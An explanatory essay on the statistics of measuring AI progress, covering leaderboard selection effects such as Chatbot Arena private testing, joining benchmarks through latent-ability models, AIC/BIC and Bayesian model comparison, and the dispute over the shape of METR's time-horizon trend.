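Researchers reviewing a field's past results have sometimes found that much of the reported progress had not happened. One case is ad hoc retrieval, the task of ranking documents by how well they answer a new query. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) gathered results on standard test collections from papers at two conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. In a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues report that many papers claimed significant improvements while absolute performance on the collections did not rise at all. Lin (2018) quotes the 2009 study's conclusion that there was "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved" in at least a decade.

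The choice of comparison explains this. Suppose the best known system scores 0.30. A team can raise an old system from 0.20 to 0.24, report a gain of 20 percent and leave the record unchanged. Another team can then start again from 0.20. Adding up the claimed gains would show years of steady progress, whereas step 4 above would produce a flat line. Lin contrasts this with fields where each new paper reprints the table of earlier scores and adds its own, which makes weak comparisons easier to spot.

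Step 4 does not help when the scores aren't comparable. Metric learning trains a network to place similar items close together, such as two photographs of the same product. Researchers in the field compete largely on the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, and reported accuracy had risen dramatically. Musgrave et al. (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many papers had also changed other things, such as the network design or the optimiser. Some used misleading accuracy measures, and some tuned their systems on the test set. With these problems fixed, the newest loss functions were only marginally better than the classic ones, and sometimes no better.

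Part of the original rise may still have been real, since a better network design improves the system. That gain belongs in a record of what systems can do, but not in a record of progress in loss functions. Tuning on the test set, however, can raise the score without improving the system.

ImageNet's contests were less exposed to both problems. Every team faced the same test, and from 2011 on the organisers kept the correct labels private and did the scoring. Teams could submit several entries, and the usual tables list only each team's best. Measurement error was about 0.1 point, so choosing among a few nearly identical entries would have lowered a team's error rate by about that much, which is far too little to matter for 2012.

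### The best of many private versions

The same selection has a much larger effect on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

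They measured the effect of chance by entering one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95 percent intervals, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. The best of 27 copies would score a little over 20 points above the typical one.

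Private versions usually differ from one another, which increases the gain from choosing the best one. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20. If companies started choosing among private versions at about the same time, the Arena record would jump by a similar amount even if models kept improving at the same rate.

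Private testing can also produce several records within days. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Google model on 21 November. All three would count as separate records. Singh and colleagues think a company is unlikely to lead twice in one week unless it was testing several versions at once.

Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tried before its published lead stopped being good evidence that it has a better model than its rival. Suppose 27 versions are all exactly as good as the rival and their leads over it vary independently. The chance that at least one appears significantly better in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75 percent.

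Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them count as fewer independent tries. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, the threshold for 27 versions is the same as for 5 to 19 independent ones, so the lead has to be about 2.3 to 2.8 times its standard error, compared with 1.6 for a single version.

The result depends on how strongly the versions' scores are correlated, which is easy to misjudge. In one family of five versions, the correlation was 0.90 across individual test questions but only 0.46 for the score used to rank the versions. That score was a plain average of two benchmarks, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, accounted for 91 percent of its random variation. But when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the ranking score's correlation rose to 0.92, so even this correlation, which is the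 right one to use, depends on what they treat as random.

Yang and Chen then checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was not significant even if its developer had tried only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The third-ranked model's lead was significant on its own but not if its developer had tried three or more versions. Adjacent models in a ranking of hundreds are bound to be close, so the leaderboard may still separate good models from poor ones. But a rule that keeps every result above the previous best will include improvements no larger than the noise.

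### Four ways to prepare a modern frontier

Recent AI records include enough models to try several rules for selecting results from the same data. Epoch AI did this when it tested whether progress had sped up since 2023, fitting its candidate curves to four versions of each record.

| Version | Data points |
|---|---|
| Best on release | Each model that scored strictly higher than all earlier releases |
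| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants |
| Daily best | The best score so far, for every day |
| Daily interpolated | A value for every day on the straight line between one record and the next |

Named releases include models that failed to set a record, which removes much of the bias from keeping only record-setters. The two daily versions weight every month equally, regardless of how many models came out.

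Epoch AI added the interpolated version because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose capability rises by 12 points a year and a new model comes out once a year. The daily best stays flat between releases, so it is on average 6 points behind capability. If releases become monthly, it is only half a point behind. The daily best gains an extra 5.5 points, which looks like a jump although the rate of progress never changed. The interpolated version stays on the same line throughout.

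Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held for all four versions, so the acceleration it found is unlikely to come from how it picked frontier models or from a faster pace of releases. The agreement among versions doesn't rule out problems in the scores themselves, such as private selection, because all four start from the same scores.

The daily versions would work poorly for a record as sparse as ImageNet's. Interpolation would spread AlexNet's improvement evenly over the 353 days since the previous contest, turning any jump into a short, steep slope. Both versions would also turn five results into more than 1,400 values between the 2010 and 2014 contests, and a regression that treated those values as independent would give standard errors that are far too small.

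## Joining records when benchmarks are replaced

The ImageNet record has only two results before 2012, so it would help to extend it backwards with the image benchmarks of the 2000s. These were much smaller. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) counts about 9,000 images in Caltech-101, 30,000 in PASCAL VOC and 37,000 in LabelMe, against more than 3 million in ImageNet when it appeared in 2009. The PASCAL VOC contest, which ran until 2012, began with only four object categories, according to *Low-Power Computer Vision* (2019). A single series for 2005–2015 therefore has to join different benchmarks around 2010, just before the suspected break, and a mistake in joining them can look like a break in the trend.

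Extending the record past 2017 would require joining another benchmark to it. By then the winning ImageNet error had fallen to 2.25 percent, and the organisers retired the classification task (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

### How a join creates a false break

Suppose systems improve by exactly 2 points a year on an old test. After year 3, researchers switch to a new test on which the same system scores 20 points lower.

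| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 60 | 62 | 64 | | | |
| New test, 20 points harder | | | | 46 | 48 | 50 |
| Joined by adding 20 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Joined by adding 28 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| New test with a narrower spread of difficulty | | | | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Joined by adding 20 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 71 | 76 |

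Adding 20 recovers the steady trend, while adding 28 creates a false jump of 8 points. In the last two rows, the new test's tasks are close together in difficulty, so a small improvement lets a system solve many of them. Its scores rise by 5 points a year, and the joined series shows a false bend even with the right offset. To remove the bend, we would also have to divide the new test's gains by 2.5, a factor we can call the stretch.

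Both false breaks fit the segmented-regression equation perfectly, so no break test on the joined series can distinguish them from real breaks. To do that, we need outside information about how the two benchmarks compare.

For 2012, a wrong stretch is a bigger risk than a wrong offset. Suppose we had yearly results from an older benchmark for 2005–2009, followed by the ImageNet winners, and fitted separate lines before and after 2012. An offset error of δ would not change the estimated jump, because the earlier line would tilt just enough to cancel the error at 2012. It would change the estimated bend by about 0.18δ a year. To produce the whole ImageNet bend of 0.36 a year in log error, we would have to misjudge the older benchmark's error rates by a factor of about seven. A wrong stretch would multiply most of the old rate of progress. If we mistakenly halved the gains on the older benchmark,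 the later speed-up would look roughly twice as large.

### Joining through systems tested on both

The most direct way to join two benchmarks is to use systems tested on both. If we know the stretch, one shared system gives the offset. Two shared systems of different ability also give the stretch, which is the gap between their scores on the new test divided by the gap on the old one. If they are 4 points apart on the old test and 10 on the new one, the stretch is 2.5.

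This is unreliable when the gap is small. If luck typically moves each score on the old test by 1 point, the gap of 4 is uncertain by about 1.4 points, which makes the stretch uncertain by about a third. The best systems of any one year tend to score close together, so a good estimate requires running old, weak systems on the new test, which researchers have little reason to do.

### Rescaling against people or chance

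We can do without shared systems if we put both benchmarks on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is human performance:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (human − chance)

The result depends on which humans we use as the baseline. AlexNet got 83.6 percent of its ImageNet photographs right. Random guessing would get 0.5 percent, because a system has five guesses among 1,000 categories. AlexNet's rescaled score is 0.88 against a practised person, whose error Russakovsky and colleagues measured at 5.1 percent. It is 1.03 against AI Impacts' five untrained volunteers, whose median score was 81 percent. If we used a practised person on one benchmark and untrained people on the other, the join could contain a false step of about 0.15.

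Rescaling two benchmarks so that the ends of their scales match doesn't make the scores in between comparable. The same system can score 0.8 on a benchmark with many easy photographs and a few very hard ones, but 0.5 on one with a more even mix of difficulty, so a false bend can remain after rescaling.

### A latent-ability model

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates the offsets and stretches of many benchmarks at once. The researchers assume that a single hidden, or latent, number describes each model's capability and determines its score on every benchmark:

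score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50 percent. α is the benchmark's slope, which is high when its tasks are similar in difficulty. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and not the noise of earlier calculations. D corresponds to the offset in the example above, and α to the stretch.

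In the fitted model, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, they would score 31 and 79 percent.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every C and every D leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and so each predicted score. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. This choice can't create or hide a break, because shifting or stretching the whole scale keeps straight lines straight. But the resulting numbers have no meaning outside the model. *BRIDGE* (2026) deals with this problem by tying its difficulty scale to the time people need to complete each task.

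The fit covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The researchers had 1,324 of about 6,800 possible scores, and used them to estimate about 250 parameters by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. A model scored on both an old benchmark and a new one links the two, and chains of such models link benchmarks that have no models in common.

The result is fairly stable. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the rate of progress at the frontier mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main fit. They also checked whether developers distort the scale by training for well-known tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress, on benchmarks whose scores the big laboratories publish than on others, but random splits of the benchmarks often gave a difference as large.

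### What goes wrong near 0 and 100 percent

Scores give little information about capability near either end of a benchmark's range. With a slope of 1, a model 4 units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2 percent, and one 5 units above it scores 99.3 percent. At the frontier's average pace, that 1.1-point difference represents almost two years of progress.

Real floors and ceilings make this worse, because the equation assumes they are exactly 0 and 100 percent. Epoch AI notes that guessing on four-option questions gives 25 percent. With a slope of 1, the equation places any model that scores 25 percent about 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty, even if it can't answer a single question. If 5 percent of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95 percent, which places it about 2.9 units above the difficulty however capable it is. Progress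 then seems to stall as scores approach the ceiling and to recover when researchers move to the next benchmark, which can look like a bend at the join.

The researchers think their statistical model probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few AI models do well on these, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. A score of 2 percent fits a benchmark whose difficulty is 3.9 units above the AI model's ability, with a slope of 1, but it also fits one only 1 unit above, with a slope of 4. If the estimated difficulty is too high, the AI models that start to do well on the benchmark are rated too highly, and recent progress looks faster than it was. The method's 38 percent false-alarm rate on artificial data probably doesn't include much of this effect, because the researchers kept only artificial scores between 5 and 95 percent.

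ImageNet was never on the flat part of the curve in this period, since the first winner already got 72 percent of photographs right. It is hard to join to earlier benchmarks because too few systems were tested on both.

### Whether the image benchmarks of 2005–2015 overlap enough

*Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) lists results on ImageNet's 2012 test, PASCAL VOC's 2007 and 2012 tests, Caltech-101 and its larger successor, Caltech-256. Ten entries have an ImageNet score and at least one other, and all ten are deep networks from 2013 or 2014. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) adds another family of deep networks, tested on the same benchmarks. The Fisher vector, the method all of AlexNet's rivals used in 2012, has only one score in Chatfield and colleagues' list, 68.0 on VOC 2007.

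We can test how useful this overlap is by joining VOC 2007 to ImageNet with the seven networks that have scores on both, leaving out one that Chatfield and colleagues had retrained for VOC. On the logit scale, which matches the latent-ability equation, the VOC score rises by 0.45 for each unit on ImageNet, with a 95 percent interval from 0.06 to 0.84. The interval is wide because the seven networks' ImageNet errors are so close together, between 13.1 and 18 percent.

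That uncertainty also affects the estimated rate of progress before 2012. Chatfield and colleagues give VOC 2007 scores of 54.5 for a standard 2008 method and 61.7 for the 2010 Fisher vector, a gain of 0.15 logits a year. Converted to the ImageNet scale, this is 0.33 a year, with a range from about 0.18 to 2.5. The ImageNet winners gained 0.50 a year from 2012 to 2014. Progress after 2012 could therefore have been anywhere from a fifth as fast as before to almost three times as fast.

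Differences in implementation add to the scatter. On VOC 2007, the re-creation of AlexNet in *DeCAF* (2013) scored 73.4, the one in *WebVision Database* (2017) scored 75.7, and a similar network from Chatfield and colleagues scored 77.4. This 4-point range is more than half the gain from 2008 to 2010.

Unlike earlier methods, the deep networks had also learned their features from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs before they were tested on the older benchmarks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, compared such a network with the best results from other methods.

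| Benchmark | Measure | Best other method | Deep network trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 2012 | Top-5 error | 26.2% | 14.8% |
| Caltech-101 | Accuracy | 84.3% | 86.5% |
| Caltech-256 | Accuracy | 55.2% | 74.2% |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | Mean average precision | 82.2 | 79.0 |

When Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on Caltech-101 alone, its accuracy was 46.5 percent, far below the 84.3 percent that another method had reached in 2009. So the network's score on the older benchmark depends heavily on ImageNet's photographs as well as its design. Zeiler and Fergus also found 44 of Caltech-101's images and 243 of Caltech-256's in the ImageNet training set, and retrained their networks without those images.

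We could avoid joining records by following VOC 2007 alone, since researchers kept using it after 2012. In Chatfield and colleagues' chart, the score rose from 61.7 in 2010 to 73.4 in late 2013 and 82.4 in 2014. The logarithm of the shortfall from 100 fell by about 0.09 a year from 2008 to 2010, by about 0.11 a year from then to late 2013, and by 0.41 in less than a year after that. That looks like a change in 2013 or 2014 rather than 2012, but the chart shows only selected methods and has nothing between 2010 and late 2013. The test photographs stayed the same throughout, while the training data grew enormously.

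Too few systems have been scored on both benchmarks to join the records reliably. The missing results are ImageNet scores for the conventional systems of 2005–2010. Researchers could still produce them, since Chatfield and colleagues published their code and several teams used Fisher vectors on ImageNet's photographs for the 2012 contest.

### One number for many skills

Testing more systems on both benchmarks wouldn't settle whether one number can describe a system's ability. If it could, systems would rank in the same order on every benchmark, apart from noise. The image results fit this poorly. On the logit scale, Zeiler and Fergus's network was 0.85 ahead of the best other method on Caltech-256, 0.18 ahead on Caltech-101 and 0.20 behind on VOC 2012. Joining the records through Caltech-256 would suggest a large jump, but joining them through VOC 2012 would suggest none.

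The comparison is a little unfair to the single-number model, because the best other method was a different system on each benchmark. Zeiler and Fergus also used a classifier that gives one label per photograph, although PASCAL photographs often contain several objects. Chatfield and colleagues later scored 83.2 on VOC 2012 with a network they had retrained for that benchmark, just above the older record of 82.2.

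When systems have several skills, a join can create a bend even with a perfect offset and stretch. Suppose recall improves by 1 unit a year and reasoning by 2, at constant rates. If the old benchmarks test 80 percent recall and 20 percent reasoning, the combined score rises by 1.2 units a year. If the new ones reverse the mix, it rises by 1.8. The joined record then shows a 50 percent acceleration, although neither skill improved any faster.

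Recent language models may be becoming harder to describe with one number. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and measured how much of the variation was explained by the first principal component, a single weighted combination of scores. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, it explained 92 percent for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent for seven models released in the next six months, and 64 percent for four models released after that. A change-point test dated the decline to early 2024 (p = 0.004).

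Krakauer treats much of this as provisional. Consecutive values in the tested sequence share all but one of their models, and the test can't distinguish a steady trend from a sudden change. No second component was stronger than chance would produce, and the last group was too small to test. With all the models pooled, the first component still explained more than 90 percent of the variance, partly because later models are better at everything. On a slightly larger set of five benchmarks, removing each benchmark's trend over time cut the share from 90 to 77 percent.

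The date matters because Epoch AI's capability scale bends in April 2024. If models began to specialise around then, it would support Lewis's argument that newer benchmarks account for part of the 2024 acceleration. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) has related evidence. Ability estimates from different benchmarks agreed closely for most of its pre-training benchmarks, but less closely for its test-time benchmarks, which it uses to study extra computing while a model answers.

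*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that analysts should check whether one ability drives the answers before they fit a single-ability model. That check requires results for individual questions, and Epoch AI had only average scores for many of its benchmarks. Its researchers point out that, with averages, splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count twice in the fit, even though no model's answers had changed.

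## Comparing jump, bend and smooth models on the same data

The Chow test can compare one line with two because a single line is a special case of two lines. Neither a quadratic nor a pair of lines is a special case of the other, so we need another way to choose between smooth acceleration and a break. We can't just pick the model with the smallest residual sum of squares, because extra parameters can always fit some of the noise. The methods in this section differ in how they correct for this.

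### Criteria that charge for each parameter

Two common criteria add a penalty to a measure of misfit, and the model with the lowest total wins. For a regression with normal noise they are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the noise. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is designed to find the model that will predict new data best. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximately identifies the most probable model. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, a model's probability is roughly proportional to its prior probability times e^(−BIC/2) when there is plenty of data. BIC usually penalizes extra parameters more than AIC does, but only when there are at least eight points. With five points, the penalty per parameter is 1.6 for BIC and 2 for AIC.

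The table applies both to the logarithm of the ImageNet winners' errors, with the contests a year apart.

| Model | Fitted coefficients | RSS | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 0.0598 | −16.1 | −17.3 |
| Jump only, at the 2012 contest | 3 | 0.0595 | −14.2 | −15.7 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.0116 | −22.3 | −23.9 |
| Bend only, at the 2011 contest | 3 | 0.0083 | −24.0 | −25.5 |
| Two lines, with a break at the 2012 contest | 4 | 0.0081 | −22.2 | −24.1 |

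The BICs of the quadratic and the two lines differ by only 0.2, which amounts to odds of about 1.1 to 1 in favor of the two lines. If we also count the break date as a parameter, since people chose it after seeing the scores, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of the quadratic. A pure jump has a worse BIC than a single line, because the best-fitting jump is a 3 percent increase in error.

Both criteria strongly favor every model with a change of rate over the single line. BIC gives odds of about 27 to 1 for the quadratic over the line. Because the quadratic includes the line as a special case, we can also compare them with an ordinary significance test, which gives p = 0.10. With five points, BIC's approximation makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

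Statisticians have a correction for small samples. The course notes *Unit 7* credit it to Hurvich and Tsai, who proposed it in 1989 because AIC favours complicated models when there are many parameters for the number of points. The corrected version, AICc, adds

2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

to AIC. For a single line through five points, k is 3 and the correction is 24. For the quadratic, k is 4 and the formula divides by zero. For two lines it gives −60, a reward for complexity. AICc is therefore undefined or meaningless for every model we want to compare. Even where it works, it rates the single line (7.9) below a flat line with no progress at all (3.6), although the winning error fell by three-quarters.

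The standard formulas also penalize a break date too lightly. AIC often selects far too many breaks, as *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) notes. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025) derives a separate penalty for each kind of break. For straight lines, a bend adds 4 to the penalty and a break with a jump adds 10, because a search over dates has more chances to find a spurious jump than a spurious bend. On ImageNet, with the date estimated from the data, the joined bend keeps its AIC of −22.2 and the two separate lines rise to −16.2, level with the single line. These penalties also come from large-sample theory, so the exact numbers mean little for five points.

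### Predicting results the model has not seen

Cross-validation fits each model to part of the data and measures how well it predicts the rest. It has no separate penalty for parameters, so a needless one lowers a model's score only if it makes the predictions worse. For forecasting, the natural version is an expanding window, in which we fit each model to the earlier results, predict the later ones, add the next result to the fitted data and repeat.

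Fitting two lines takes at least two results on each side of the break, so the ImageNet record allows one such test for all five models. We can fit the models to the first four winners and predict the fifth. For the last column, we fit them to all five winners and predict the 2017 winner.

| Model | 2014 winner, predicted from 2010–2013 | 2017 winner, predicted from 2010–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 8.9% | 2.5% |
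| Jump only | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Quadratic | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Bend only | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Two lines | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Actual error | 6.7% | 2.25% |

The quadratic predicts 2014 best but is by far the worst for 2017, while the pure jump is worst for 2014 and best for 2017. In the quadratic, the yearly fall in log error grows from 0.13 in 2010 to 0.60 in 2014 and 0.95 in 2017, which a real record could hardly keep up. The two slowest models do well in 2017, but that doesn't prove there was no bend, since progress may have slowed after 2014 because the error was approaching a floor set by wrong labels. The result of a test on a single later point also depends mostly on chance variation in that point.

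### Bayesian comparison and the choice of prior

A Bayesian comparison calculates how probable the observed data are under each model, averaged over all the parameter values that the model allows. The ratio of two such averages is the **Bayes factor**. Each average is weighted by a prior, which is how plausible we thought each parameter value was before seeing the data, and we have to state one for every parameter. Flexible models are penalized because spreading the prior over values that the data contradict lowers the average. BIC assumes a standard prior, so we don't have to state our own.

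We compare a single straight line with a line that bends at the 2011 contest but doesn't jump. We assume the noise σ is known and give the change in slope, S, a normal prior centred on zero. The table shows how strongly the five winning results favour the bend for different widths of that prior.

| Standard deviation of the prior for S, per year | Bayes factor for the bend if σ = 0.09 | Bayes factor for the bend if σ = 0.2 |
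|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

With a prior standard deviation of 0.3, we expect changes of about the size people have claimed for 2012, and the data favour the bend by nearly 6 to 1 if the noise is small. With a standard deviation of 10, a common default for a "weakly informative" prior, the same data favour the single line by 3 to 1. The wider prior treats a change as ordinary even if it would make error shrink thousands of times faster each year. The bend model therefore gives much of its probability to outcomes far from the data, which lowers its score. A vague prior does little harm when we only want to estimate S, but it can decide the result when we compare models.

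The second column of factors matters as much, because we can't tell from the record whether σ is 0.09 or 0.2, and at 0.2 the factors give no real evidence for a bend under any prior in the table.

This method can handle an unknown break date. If we think a bend at the 2011 contest and one at the 2012 contest are equally likely, we average their Bayes factors, 5.7 and 2.1, to get 3.9. This average already includes the dates that fit less well, whereas the sup-F test uses only the best-fitting date and raises its threshold to compensate.

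### Epoch AI's eight curves

The fullest comparison of this kind on AI records is a study that Epoch AI published in April 2026, testing whether progress had sped up since 2023. It used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, after adjusting for scores that guessing would achieve and for problems with a ceiling below 100 percent.

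It fitted eight curves to each, listed here roughly from slowest to fastest growth.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new rate when reasoning models arrived |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with a break if BIC prefers it | A possible bend at an estimated date |
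| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A rate that grows by the same proportion each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

Because the time horizon is already on a log scale, a single line there means exponential growth in task length.

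The study then compared the curves by prediction.

1. Fit each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the Capabilities Index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.
2. Use each curve to predict all later results.
3. Add the next result and repeat.
4. Average the prediction errors over results within six months of each cutoff. Epoch AI settled on six months in advance as the main measure, though it also calculated errors for the next result alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months.
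5. Drop one result at a time and redo the ranking. A curve counts as one of the best if it beats the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these reruns.

For the versions of the data with a value for every day, the last step drops blocks covering a tenth of the record. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

The reasoning split did best on three of the four measures, showing both the one-off jump and the slope two to three times steeper. On WeirdML a single line did best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML may reward different skills, because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models to work under those limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a break there would have been hard to detect. The three measures on which progress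 sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models heavily because a computer can check the answers.

The reasoning split has more parameters than most of its rivals, so its success at predicting held-out data is better evidence than a close fit would be. But cross-validation checks only the fitted coefficients, and the people who chose the candidate curves already knew that reasoning models had done well. An analyst in June 2024 would not have thought of that curve. We face the same hindsight problem with AlexNet.

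The piecewise model also has a weakness on the daily versions of the data, because BIC treats hundreds of copied or interpolated values as independent results and would favor almost any break. Epoch AI's main conclusions don't depend on those versions, so this probably didn't decide the outcome.

On any one measure, several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split, and Epoch AI says it can't estimate the growth rate precisely. Six months is a short test, because a bend and a gentle curve that match on past data will still be close six months later.

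### The dispute over the shape of METR's curve

The sharpest disagreement about shape is over METR's time horizons. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), fitted a plain exponential to 12 frontier models and explained at least 96 percent of the variation in log horizon. METR rejected curves with more parameters because they would probably overfit so few points. It argued that an S-curve looks exponential early on, so nobody could predict when a plateau would come until growth showed signs of levelling off. METR adds on its estimates page that tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

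In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) found a plateau plausible. They fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier models and put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve for reasons that have little to do with AI. Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes and fitted the S-curve to minimise those errors, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10 percent miss on a two-hour horizon outweighs a hundredfold miss on a two-second one, so the last few models determine the result. The S-curve also has one more parameter, and both errors were measured on the same data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and call their curve an alternative to consider, not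 a rebuttal.

A newer model soon exceeded the ceiling their forecast implied. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above 270 minutes. METR had already measured 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the 15 models stop at November. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes. METR's switch to new tasks raised GPT-5's figure by 55 percent, but adjusting for that lifts the ceiling only to about 420 minutes.

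Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among S-curves announced too early, ahead of official forecasts of solar power and birth rates. The essay's rule for an unexplained trend is to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting AI's scaling era from 2019, the essay puts the chance of the trend ending within two years at 22 percent. If the current trend instead began with a bend in 2024 and has lasted two years, the same rule gives 50 percent.

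The plain exponential's forecast was also too low. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 250 minutes by February 2026, or about 390 on the new tasks, and Opus 4.6 was far above both figures. Ge and colleagues also had a second model, which multiplied an S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning and placed the second inflection in June 2026. Its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so they were also far too low for Opus 4.6.

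The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* models task difficulty and AI ability together, and compares four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fit the past about equally well, and their predicted success rates had identical accuracy scores, but they gave different forecasts.

| Growth of ability over time | Horizon reaches one month of human work | Horizon reaches 125 years |
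|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth in horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from its prior, so the data carried almost no information about it. *Think Fast* (2026), which studied how well models answer without writing out their reasoning, had a similar problem. An exponential curve explained 87 percent of the variation and a hyperbolic curve 82 percent, but the date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite varied widely across resamples of the data.

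A METR researcher replied that the post had used only recent AI models, and that some of the shapes would fit the record back to 2019 badly. The author refitted the shapes to all the AI models and found the same near-tie, along with a visible kink that no smooth curve fitted well. Korenblit, a data-science student, then added a statistical model with one bend. The bend fell in early 2024, and the slope was more than seven times steeper after it. This model received 64 percent of the weight in a comparison with a straight line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

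The near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The post's main criterion removes observations one at a time and checks how well the model predicts them. If each observation is one system's result on one task, as is usual with such data, the system's results on the other tasks already show how able it is, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Hiding all the later AI models, as Epoch AI did, is a harder test of a trend and more relevant to forecasting. This objection doesn't affect the post's long-range point, because even Epoch AI's test covers only months ahead. The author also let AI coding tools choose the priors and did not check how much those priors affected the forecasts.

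The newest horizons matter most for telling the curves apart, but they are also the least certain. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of relating success to task length lowered recent horizons by up to 35 percent. Excluding tasks with public descriptions cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Lower values for the latest models would make the record look less like an accelerating curve.

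Another correction works in the opposite direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon in 2023, about 4 minutes, was within that range. If progress were measured by difficulty, the gains since models passed 30 minutes would look faster relative to earlier gains than they do on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

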